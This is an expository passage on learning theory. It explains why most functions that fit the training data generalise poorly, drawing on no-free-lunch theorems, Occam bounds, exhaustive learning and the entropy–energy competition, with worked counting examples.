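# The entropic factor in generalisation: why most functions that fit the training data have high test error

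## Functions, training data and the puzzle of good generalisation

In supervised machine learning, a computer program receives examples with their correct answers, or labels, and produces a rule that assigns labels to new cases. The rule generalises if it labels the new cases correctly. Fitting the examples does not guarantee this, because many rules can fit every example but give different labels to new cases. A modern neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, and nearly all of those that fit its examples do about as well as guessing on new cases. The entropic factor is the number of fitting rules at each rate of error on new cases. The name comes from physics, where entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements correspond to one large-scale state. A program that chose at random among the fitting rules would almost always choose one that generalises badly. Neural networks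 usually find rules that generalise well, and researchers have argued about the reason since the 1990s.

### A learning problem with eight inputs

*Learning From Data* (Abu Mostafa, 2012) uses a problem small enough to write out in full. Each input consists of three yes/no answers, written as 1 or 0, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible inputs. Every input has a label, also 0 or 1. A function here assigns a label to each of the eight inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. One of them, the target function, gives the true label for every input. The learner does not know which function is the target and sees only five inputs with their labels, which form the training set. The remaining three inputs form the test set, which is used to check the learner's answers on inputs it has not seen.

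| Input | Label in the training set | "An odd number of 1s" | "Exactly one 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | not seen | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | not seen | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | not seen | 1 | 0 |

A consistent function labels every training example correctly. The five examples fix five of the eight labels and leave three open, so 2^3 = 8 functions are consistent and the other 248 are not. The last two columns of the table show two of the eight, which differ only on the input 111.

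Test error is the fraction of inputs outside the training set that a function labels wrongly. If the target is "an odd number of 1s", then "exactly one 1" has a test error of one third. If the target is another of the eight functions, "exactly one 1" may have a test error of zero, two thirds or one. Test error therefore depends on the target, so the training set alone doesn't determine it.

The five examples also don't help in choosing among the eight functions. Abu Mostafa points out that as long as nothing else is known about the target, any three labels for the unseen inputs are as good as any other three. Averaged over the eight possible targets, every guess gets one and a half of the three labels right, the same as coin flips. Most people would still rather bet on one of the two rules in the table than on a function that labels 101 with 1 and 110 with 0. This preference doesn't come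 from the examples. It is an inductive bias, which is any tendency of a learner to end up with some functions that fit the examples more often than others.

Nobody can list all the possible inputs when they are photographs instead of three-digit strings. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore define functions only on the images in the training and test sets, which keeps the set of inputs finite. With ten kinds of object and 10,000 test images, 10^10,000 functions fit the training data, and exactly one of them makes no mistakes on the test set.

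### How parameters determine a function

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a fixed operation to the result. A common operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Once all the parameters have values, rounding the network's final output for each input to a label gives a function from inputs to labels. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) call the mapping from parameter values to functions the parameter-function map.

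A small network for the eight-input problem makes the map concrete. Let s be the number of 1s in the input, and let the network have three ReLU units feeding one output:

output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + c·ReLU(s − 2)

The label is 1 if the output exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 for inputs with no 1s, 1 for inputs with one and 0 for inputs with two. The value of c affects the output only for 111, where the output is c − 1. The network therefore expresses only two functions across the infinitely many values of c. It expresses "an odd number of 1s" if c is above 1.5 and "exactly one 1" otherwise. Both functions are consistent, so the network is an interpolator (a network that expresses a consistent function) for every value of c.

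Symmetry, like rounding, is one reason why so many settings give the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged on every input. A layer of three units therefore has six equivalent orderings, and a layer of h units has h factorial. For a ReLU unit, the output also stays the same if the incoming weights and the added constant are doubled and the outgoing weights are halved. For a unit that uses the tanh function, an S-shaped curve through zero, it stays the same if the signs of the constant and all the incoming and outgoing weights are flipped. Zhao and colleagues attribute a significant part of the redundancy in large networks to symmetries of this kind.

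Nothing requires the redundancy to be equal for all functions, and it is very far from equal.

### The prior and the posterior over functions

To measure the inequality, draw all the parameters at random from a fixed distribution and see which function the network expresses. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the draw yields the function f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues write it as

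P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

where θ stands for the parameters, M for the parameter-function map and P_par for the distribution of the draw. The bracket equals 1 where the parameters express f and 0 where they do not, so the integral adds up the share of parameter space that belongs to f. That share is the parameter volume of f.

If we fix everything in the small network above except c, and draw c from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, c exceeds 1.5 about 7% of the time. "An odd number of 1s" therefore has a probability of about 0.07 and "exactly one 1" about 0.93. With a standard deviation of 10, the probabilities become about 0.44 and 0.56. This example exaggerates how much the distribution matters. For full networks of ReLU units, earlier work that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues cite found that reasonable choices of P_par made little difference to P(f).

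When engineers choose an architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect), they also choose a prior over functions, usually without intending to. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes inductive bias as a choice of prior that is often implicit in the design.

The training set S enters through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

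P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The left-hand side is the posterior over functions. The likelihood, P(S|f), is the probability of seeing these training labels if f were the target. When the labels carry no noise, the likelihood is 1 if f matches every label and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore zero for functions that don't fit the training data, and for those that do, it is their prior probability divided by P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit.

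In the eight-input problem, if all 256 functions have equal prior probability, P(S) is 8/256 and each consistent function has a posterior probability of 1/8. Suppose instead that "exactly one 1" has a prior probability of 0.03 and the other seven consistent functions share 0.01. Then P(S) is 0.04, and the posterior probability of "exactly one 1" is 0.75. In both cases, the data rule out 248 functions but leave the odds among the remaining eight unchanged. With noisy labels, the data would also change the odds among the remaining functions, because a function that misses a label could still be the target, and the likelihood would favour functions with fewer misses.

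One could train a network by repeatedly drawing all its parameters at random until it fits the training data. This would be hopelessly slow, but the resulting function would be a random sample from the posterior. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on a few examples at a time. SGD might find the consistent functions with probabilities quite different from those in the posterior, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues define a separate quantity, the probability that SGD arrives at f from a random start.

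### Breiman's question and the random-label experiment

Scientists had good reasons to expect large networks to fail. In a commentary for the University of Oxford, Ard Louis, a physicist and co-author of both Mingard papers, retells a story told by Freeman Dyson. Dyson showed Enrico Fermi some calculations that closely matched Fermi's data. Fermi asked how many free parameters they used. Dyson said four, and Fermi recalled John von Neumann's boast that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. If a model can fit any data, a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. Such a model is also likely to overfit, which means capturing accidents of the examples that do not recur in new data.

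Statistical learning theory turned part of this intuition into theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the central theorem, which concerns the capacity of a class of functions, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the training set is large enough, then with high probability every function in the class has a training error close to its error on new data. This guarantee weakens as the capacity increases.

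Neural networks with more parameters than training examples still did well on unseen data. In a 1995 commentary on refereeing papers for the NeurIPS conference, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily overparameterised neural networks do not overfit their data. His question became a standard statement of the puzzle.

Two decades later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle much sharper in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several networks twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The runs below used no regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images).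 In every run, the network fitted at least 99.8% of the training labels, whether true or random.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

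Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The optimiser and its settings were the same for true and random labels, and training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with a single hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each.

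Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment rules out the possibility that the number of parameters overstates a network's flexibility because SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the network can express. If that subset had low capacity, training error would have to be close to test error even on random labels. Test error on random labels is unavoidably about 90%, so training would fail, yet it succeeded. This result does not contradict the theorems, which guarantee good generalisation for classes of low capacity and leave open whether a class of high capacity does well on a particular problem.

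So the explanation must lie in which of the consistent functions the learner ends up with. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still describe the reasons as unclear, and researchers disagree about how much is due to SGD and how much to the architecture. A popular answer is that networks favour simple functions, those with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to low error on new data, so the answer needs a further assumption about the problems networks are used on. The objection seems right, since in the eight-input problem a preference for simple rules helps only if the target is simple.

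### Generalising at all, and generalising better

Mingard, Rees and colleagues warn against confusing Breiman's question with the question most engineers work on, which is how to improve a network that already generalises. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Guessing scores 10%, so most of the improvement over chance came without either technique. Regularisation helped more on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.84%, but guessing there scores only 0.1%, so most of the improvement over chance again came without regularisation.

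Breiman's question also applies to learners other than neural networks. Zhang and colleagues exactly fitted the training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a kernel method, which amounts to solving one large system of linear equations. Without regularisation, the method misclassified 1.2% of the test digits. Louis concedes in his University of Oxford commentary that an answer covering all such learners will be too coarse to rank one architecture above another on a given task.

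### What decides the outcome

Three things determine which function a learner learns and how well that function generalises: the number of functions at each level of test error, the learner's bias towards some functions over others, and the data.

Most functions that fit the training data generalise poorly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied a larger version of the eight-input problem, in which seven yes/no answers gave 128 possible inputs. The learner saw 64 of them. About 2 × 10^19 functions were consistent with this training set, and a learner that picked among them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

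A learner's preference for some functions over others can outweigh the greater number of functions that fit the training data but have high test error. These preferences differ between learners. The small Inception network and the fully connected network in the table above have similar numbers of parameters and fitted the same training images perfectly, but their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points. The preferences may come from the architecture's prior, the optimiser, or both.

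The training examples rule out functions that don't fit them, and the target determines which of the remaining functions generalise well. Replacing the true labels with random ones reduced the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78%, even though the network and its optimiser were unchanged.

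## How the functions that fit the data are spread over test error

Consistent functions can differ only on the inputs outside the training set. Suppose there are n of these test inputs and two possible labels. A function with k test errors labels k of the inputs wrongly and the other n − k correctly. Each input has only one wrong label, so the choice of which k inputs to get wrong settles the whole function. The entropic factor is the number of ways to make that choice, which is the binomial coefficient:

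ρ(ε) = C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!), where ε = k/n

In the eight-input problem, n is 3. One of the eight consistent functions makes no errors, three make one error, three make two, and one makes three. These counts are the same for every target.

### One hundred test images

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues applied the count to 100 test images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as even or odd. There are 2^100 functions that fit the training data, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

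| Test errors out of 100 | Number of consistent functions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 × 10^-31 |
| 3 or fewer | 166,751 | 1.3 × 10^-25 |
| 10 or fewer | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^-17 |
| 47 to 53 | 6.5 × 10^29 | 52% |
| 40 to 60 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 96% |

A computer that randomly drew a billion consistent functions per second would need about 240 million years, on average, to find one with three or fewer test errors. The networks that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained with SGD on this task averaged about two test errors.

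For large n, Stirling's approximation to the factorial, n! ≈ (n/e)^n, gives a more convenient form:

C(n, k) ≈ 2^(nH(k/n)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

H is the binary entropy, which is 0 when ε is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at ε = 1/2. The approximation is rough. For three errors in 100 it gives about 711,000 instead of 161,700, but a factor of four hardly matters when the counts run from 1 to 10^29.

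For n test inputs, the share of functions with error ε is then about 2^(−n(1 − H(ε))). At 3% error, 1 − H is about 0.81, so each additional test input divides the share by about 1.75. As n grows, most functions have test error closer to 50%. The standard deviation of the test error is 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 inputs and half a point for 10,000.

| Test inputs | Share of functions with 47% to 53% error | Share with 3% error or less |
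|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 1.3 × 10^-25 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2 × 10^-244 |
| 10,000 | all but about two in a billion | 2 × 10^-2427 |

With c possible labels, there are c − 1 ways to be wrong about each input, so the number of functions that make k errors on n test inputs becomes C(n, k)(c − 1)^k. This number peaks at an error of about 1 − 1/c, the error rate of random guessing. For ten classes and 100 test images, the peak is at 90 errors, and functions that get at least half of the images right make up about 6 × 10^-24 of the total.

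The name "entropic" comes from physics, where the same count appears. In a row of magnetic atoms that each point up or down independently, many arrangements have the same number of atoms pointing up, and the entropy is a constant times the logarithm of how many do. A system that wanders at random through the arrangements spends nearly all its time close to half up and half down because most of the arrangements are there, not because a force pushes it. If "pointing up" is replaced with "labelled wrongly", the number of arrangements is ρ(ε). *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, used "entropy" for the logarithm of the number of functions at each error, and *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) later took up the same usage.

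### A learner that chooses uniformly

With two labels, a learner that picks one of the consistent functions uniformly at random has an average test error of exactly 50%, for every training set and every target. This is because, for any unseen input x, each consistent function can be paired with the one that differs from it only on x. Exactly one function in each pair labels x correctly, so half of the consistent functions do. With c labels, the functions fall into groups of c instead of pairs, one function in each group labels x correctly, and the average error is 1 − 1/c.

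This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Suppose there are 128 possible inputs and the learner has seen 127 of them. Two consistent functions remain, and they differ only on the last input, so the learner has an even chance of choosing the right one. Each new example halves the number of consistent functions, but the remaining functions still split evenly on every unseen input.

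Error over all inputs, including the training examples, does fall as the training set grows. A uniform learner that has seen 64 of the 128 inputs averages 25% error by this measure, because it has memorised those 64 and guesses the rest.

Drawing a network's parameters at random until it fits the data weights each function by the volume of parameter space that produces it, rather than counting all functions equally. We therefore need a further premise about how the learner chooses before we can conclude that the learned function will generalise badly because most functions do.

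### The no-free-lunch theorems

The uniform learner performs at chance when we hold the target fixed and average over the functions it might learn. Schaffer and Wolpert instead held the learner fixed and averaged over targets. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two algorithms A and B, A does better on "as many" targets as B does. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

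Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a compact version of the no-free-lunch theorem. They assume that there are finitely many inputs and c labels, that every target is equally probable, and that only errors outside the training set count, all weighted equally. Any algorithm that predicts labels from the training data then has an expected test error of (c − 1)/c, because an unseen input has each label with probability 1/c whatever the training labels are.

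Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with an eight-input problem like Abu-Mostafa's, about whether bowls of oatmeal are tasty. After a learner has tasted six of the eight kinds of bowl, four targets remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts for the last two kinds, both predictions are right under one of these targets, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the remaining one. The numbers 1, 2, 1 are the entropic factor for n = 2, but here they count targets instead of learned functions.

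The two counts agree because test error is symmetric. Let d(h, f) be the fraction of test inputs on which the functions h and f disagree. This is the test error of h if f is the target, and equally the test error of f if h is the target. Now let q(h) be the probability that the learner picks h after seeing the training set, and t(f) the probability that f is the target, given the training labels. Then

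expected test error = Σ_h Σ_f q(h) t(f) d(h, f)

If q is uniform over the consistent functions, the sum is 1/2 for every t, which is the result for the uniform learner. If t is uniform, the sum is 1/2 for every consistent learner q, which is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a more general version, the inner product formula, and interprets it as measuring how well a learner is "aligned" with the world. A learner does better than chance only if q and t both give some functions more weight than others and their weightings match.

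The theorem applies to good learners as well as silly ones. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the 2023 preprint of their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared a uniform learner with two networks, one strongly biased towards simple functions and one less so. They note that all three would do equally badly on average over all targets. Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several algorithms on held-out data and keeps the best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst, and over all targets it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it, although Wolpert admits that targets on which it wins are hard to construct.

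The result depends on the error measure. Wolpert found that some algorithms are better than others a priori under squared error. For example, if an unseen label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a prediction of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a prediction of 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

A more recent conservation law covers kernel regression, a form of the kernel method that fitted the MNIST digits. AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes a score called learnability, which measures how much of a given function the method recovers. The learnabilities of the kernel's eigenfunctions (the basic patterns from which it builds its predictions) sum to the number of training examples, so a kernel can learn some patterns better only by learning others worse. On a finite set of inputs there are as many eigenfunctions as inputs, so the average learnability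 is the fraction of inputs in the training set.

### Are real targets uniformly distributed?

The weak point of Schaffer's law is that it averages uniformly over targets. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's mathematics but argued that the law is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Lattimore and Hutter point out that in such a universe, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Choosing the uniform distribution therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it isn't a neutral starting point.

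Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. There are few short programs, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all binary strings of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more. Fewer than one string in 10^29 can be compressed by even 100 bits.

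Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress a dataset's labels. A network assigns a probability p to the correct label of each input, and recording that label then takes about −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions need almost no bits. The total over all inputs, plus the bits needed to describe the network itself, is an upper bound on the complexity of the labels given the inputs. On most of the tabular datasets they tried, this bound was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart CIFAR-100, the bound let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random.

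They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier whose description is much shorter than the list of labels can fit them noticeably better than guessing. This agrees with the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks had more than enough parameters to store 50,000 arbitrary labels.

Real targets are not drawn uniformly from all functions, but that alone doesn't justify any particular learner. Suppose that the target always gives the label 1 to an even number of inputs, and that all targets of this kind are equally probable. This rules out half of all functions, so the distribution is far from uniform. Yet as long as at least two inputs remain unseen, each of them still has either label with probability 1/2, and every learner still averages 50% error on them. Rao and colleagues showed that the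 conservation law requires symmetries of this general sort.

Wolpert further argued that a non-uniform distribution could favour algorithm B as easily as A, and that over all possible distributions the advantages again cancel. He concluded that anyone who prefers an algorithm must formally justify the distribution that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only replaces a uniform average over functions with one over distributions, which is no better motivated, and that Wolpert must justify his assumption too. They defend a weaker statement that needs no average, which is that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving theorems and denies advocating it as a picture of the world, which seems the most useful way to take it.

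None of these replies helps the uniform learner, because they concern t, the distribution of targets, and its high error comes from q, its distribution over functions. Even if the target is as simple as "every label is 0", a learner that chooses uniformly among all consistent functions averages 50% error on unseen inputs.

### Restricted models and tied labels

The pairing argument works only if every consistent function has a partner that differs from it on a single input. If a model can't express some of these partners, the average test error can differ from chance.

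A simple threshold model labels an input 1 when a weighted sum of its digits exceeds a threshold. Suppose the model is trained on the five training inputs of the eight-input problem, but the target is "at least two 1s", so that 011 is the only training input with the label 1. The model can express five of the eight consistent functions. A uniform choice among the five has an average test error of 7/15, or about 47%. If each of the five is equally likely to be the target, the average falls to about 43%. But if the target gives all three unseen inputs the label 0, which the model can also express, the average is 53%. The restriction therefore helps on average over the targets that the model can express, but not for every target.

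Linear models of this kind can be very restrictive. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) includes Thomas Cover's 1965 formula for the number of ways in which a linear classifier with N weights can label p points:

2 · Σ C(p − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each existing labelling extends to the new point in one way, or in two if the boundary between the labels can pass exactly through that point. The number of labellings that extend in two ways equals the full count for a classifier with one weight fewer. With 10 weights and 100 points, the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^12 labellings out of 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings.

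Cover's formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no N of them are linearly dependent. Otherwise there are fewer labellings and the exact number is harder to find, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. The eight-input problem, for example, has four weights, one for each of the three digits and one for the threshold. The formula gives 128 labellings, but the true number is 104.

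Even in a small model class, most functions can have error near 50%. Haussler and colleagues analysed linear classifiers whose N weights are all +1 or −1. C(N, j) of them differ from the target in j weights, and these have an error of arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π over all inputs, if the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction. Most differ in about half of the weights, so the count again peaks at 50% error. But changing one weight changes labels all over the input space, so the training labels carry information about the unseen ones. Haussler and colleagues proved that for large N, with more than about 1.448N training examples, every consistent classifier almost certainly has zero error, so even a uniform learner would succeed.

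Large neural networks, which can fit even random labels, are much closer to the unrestricted case. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that their network could express functions with every level of test error on MNIST.

Test error is less concentrated around its average when similar inputs must share a label. Suppose that 100 test images consist of 20 groups of five nearly identical photographs, and that the target and every function available to the learner give all five photographs in a group the same label. There are then 2^20 consistent functions, about a million. Their average error is still 50%, but the standard deviation rises from 5 to 11 percentage points, and one function in a million has zero test error instead of one in 10^30. The concentration depends on the number of labels that can vary independently, which may be much smaller than the number of test images.

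Ties between test and training images change the average error. If 40 of the 100 test images are near-copies of training images and share their true labels, every function that fits the training data and gives each near-copy the same label as its training image gets those 40 right, and the average error drops from 50% to 30%. If the true labels of the 40 are instead the opposite of their training images' labels, these functions get all 40 wrong, and the average error rises to 70%.

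## How more training data removes functions with high error

A learner that chooses uniformly among all functions that fit the training data stays at chance on unseen inputs, however much data it receives. A learner with fewer functions to choose from can do much better, because a function with high error is unlikely to label every example in a large training set correctly. Below, ε is the fraction of all inputs, including those in the training set, that a function labels wrongly.

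### The survival factor

A function with error ε labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − ε. If the m training examples are independent, it labels all of them correctly with probability

(1 − ε)^m

The survival factor is the probability that a function fits every training example. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, this probability is about 35% with 10 examples, 0.5% with 50, and seven in ten billion with 200.

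Now let H be the class of functions available to the learner, let |H| be the number of functions in it, and call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. Each bad function survives with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Averages add up whether or not the functions tend to survive together, so the expected number of bad survivors is at most

|H| (1 − ε)^m

With ε = 0.1 and m = 200, a class of 2^20 functions, about a million, is expected to contain fewer than 0.001 functions that fit all the training data but have an error above 10%. Any function that fits the data, however it is chosen, will then almost certainly have an error of 10% or less. For a class of 2^128 functions, the same formula gives about 2 × 10^29.

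There are 2^128 functions on 128 inputs, and the expected number that have high error but still fit the training data is about two billion. The formula gives a larger number because it treats every function as if its error were just 10%, when most are wrong on about half of the inputs and so fit the training data far less often. Two billion is still far too many for a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit.

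### The Occam bound

The probability that at least one bad function survives can't be larger than the expected number of bad survivors. To keep it below some small δ, it is enough that |H|(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this holds whenever

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent function in the class has an error of at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m. With 2^20 functions and δ = 0.05, 169 examples guarantee an error of 10% or less. Doubling the size of the class requires only about seven more examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|.

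Blumer and colleagues gave the bound its name in *Occam's razor* (1987). They proved that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any given set of observations is also an efficient learning algorithm, in the sense Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. Length matters because there are fewer than 2^(b+1) descriptions of at most b bits, so a learner that always finds a consistent function with a short description is choosing from a small class.

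Kearns and Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, interpret this as compression. A short function that reproduces m training labels is a compressed version of those labels. Its description may get longer as m increases, as long as the length grows more slowly than m. A table that lists every training example and answers 0 for everything else also fits the training data, but its length grows in proportion to m, so the bound doesn't guarantee that it will predict new labels well.

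One example is conjunctions, which are rules such as "the first answer is yes and the fourth is no". With 20 yes/no answers, a rule can require each answer to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. If the target is one of them, 250 training examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, although there are more than a million possible inputs.

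The proof uses only the size of the class. A million functions with long, irregular tables of labels would satisfy the same bound as a million simple rules, provided that the class is chosen before the data is seen and contains a function that fits the data. Simplicity matters here only because short descriptions are a convenient way to pick out a small class.

### Error on all inputs and error on unseen inputs

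The survival factor describes how training examples remove functions with high error. This seems to conflict with the uniform learner's failure, in which the average function consistent with the examples never gets better on the unseen inputs.

Before training, C(128, k) of the 2^128 functions on 128 inputs make k mistakes, and this count peaks at 64 mistakes. After training on 64 of the inputs, a function fits the training data only if all its mistakes are on the other 64, so C(64, k) functions with k mistakes remain and the peak moves to 32. Those 32 mistakes are 25% of all inputs but 50% of the unseen ones, so the fall in overall error comes entirely from memorised training labels.

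The Occam bound is true but useless for the class of all functions of 20 yes/no answers. For this class, ln |H| is about 727,000, so the bound requires more than seven million random examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%, which is about seven times the number of possible inputs. For the conjunctions, the 250 examples cover only about 0.02% of the inputs. Memorising them hardly changes the overall error, so a low overall error has to come from correct labels on unseen inputs.

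Denker, Wittner and Cooper (1987) argued in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* that if a network can implement 2^S functions, and each example rules out at most about half of those that remain, then singling out one function takes about S examples. For a network that can implement every function, S equals the number of possible inputs, so it must be trained on all of them. They therefore advised engineers to build networks no more general than necessary.

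### Exhaustive learning

To describe training, Denker and colleagues imagined a very large number of copies of one network, each with different, fixed weights. Each training example eliminates the copies that get it wrong, so the effect of training can be measured by counting the copies that remain.

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, turned this picture into a formula for the whole learning curve, the average accuracy after each number of examples. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer give the derivation in their 1991 textbook. Functions count in proportion to their parameter volume instead of equally. Let g = 1 − ε be the accuracy of a function over all inputs, and let w₀(g) be the share of parameter volume that has accuracy g before training. On average, each new example multiplies the volume at accuracy g by g, so after m examples the distribution is

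w_m(g) = g^m w₀(g) / Σ g^m w₀(g)

where the sum runs over all values of g. The expected accuracy on the next random example is the average of g under this distribution:

G(m) = Σ g^(m+1) w₀(g) / Σ g^m w₀(g)

The starting distribution w₀, which exists before training starts, contains everything specific to the network and the task. Three different choices of w₀ show how much the result depends on it.

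| Initial distribution of accuracy | Expected error after 20 examples |
|---|---|
| Half the volume at 100%, half at 75% | 0.08% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 4.5% |
| All functions on 10,000 inputs, counted equally | 49.9% |

In the first row, there is a gap between perfect accuracy and the next-best accuracy, and the error falls exponentially with m. In the second, some functions are arbitrarily close to perfect, and the error is 1/(m + 2). Hertz and colleagues state these as the two general cases for large m. In the last row, nearly all the volume lies within about a percentage point of 50% accuracy. Multiplying by g^20 raises the average accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, the same amount a learner gains by memorising 20 of the 10,000 inputs and guessing the rest.

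Finding w₀ is difficult. Schwartz and colleagues obtained it by exhaustive enumeration for small networks with 9 to 11 inputs, which had to decide whether a row of binary digits contained two or more separate runs of 1s. They put this w₀ into the formula and compared the predicted learning curve with one calculated directly. The curves differed in detail because numerical errors had accumulated in the estimate of w₀, but they had the same shape, including the exponential approach to perfect accuracy.

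The formula relies on the approximation that all typical training sets leave about the same total volume, which Hertz and colleagues expect to hold while m is small compared with the number of possible inputs. It also relies on the assumption that training selects functions in proportion to their volume. Hertz and colleagues doubt this because real training follows a path through the space of weights and may favour some regions over others.

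Carnevali and Patarnello studied a similar question in 1987 with small networks of logic gates, as Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues describe in *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks* (2013). Carnevali and Patarnello trained the networks by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer and fewer changes for the worse as it proceeds. They then measured the learning probability, the chance that a network that fits the whole training sample is also right on every other input. A uniform learner picks at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit the sample. With five binary digits there are 32 possible inputs, and after seeing half of them this learner has a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the target.

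The gate networks did far better. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated a 1989 follow-up by the same pair, using networks of 50 gates and a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the better networks in a population. One task was to decide whether the number of 1s in the input was odd. With more input digits, the networks needed a smaller fraction of the possible inputs to reach a learning probability of one. These runs used a search algorithm, so they don't isolate the effect of volume. Goudarzi and colleagues also sampled random networks with feedback connections, 10,000 at a time, and counted how many realised each function. Some functions appeared more often than others.

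### The competition between entropy and energy

The Occam bound groups all bad functions together, and the two-billion example shows how loose this can make the bound. Haussler and colleagues instead sorted the functions into shells, each containing the functions with the same error, and applied the survival factor to each shell separately.

The result is easiest to interpret for large models. Suppose that a model has N adjustable weights, that about exp(N s(ε)) of its functions have error ε, and that there are m = αN training examples, so α is the number of examples per weight. Multiplying the count by the survival factor gives the expected number of survivors at error ε:

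exp(N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)])

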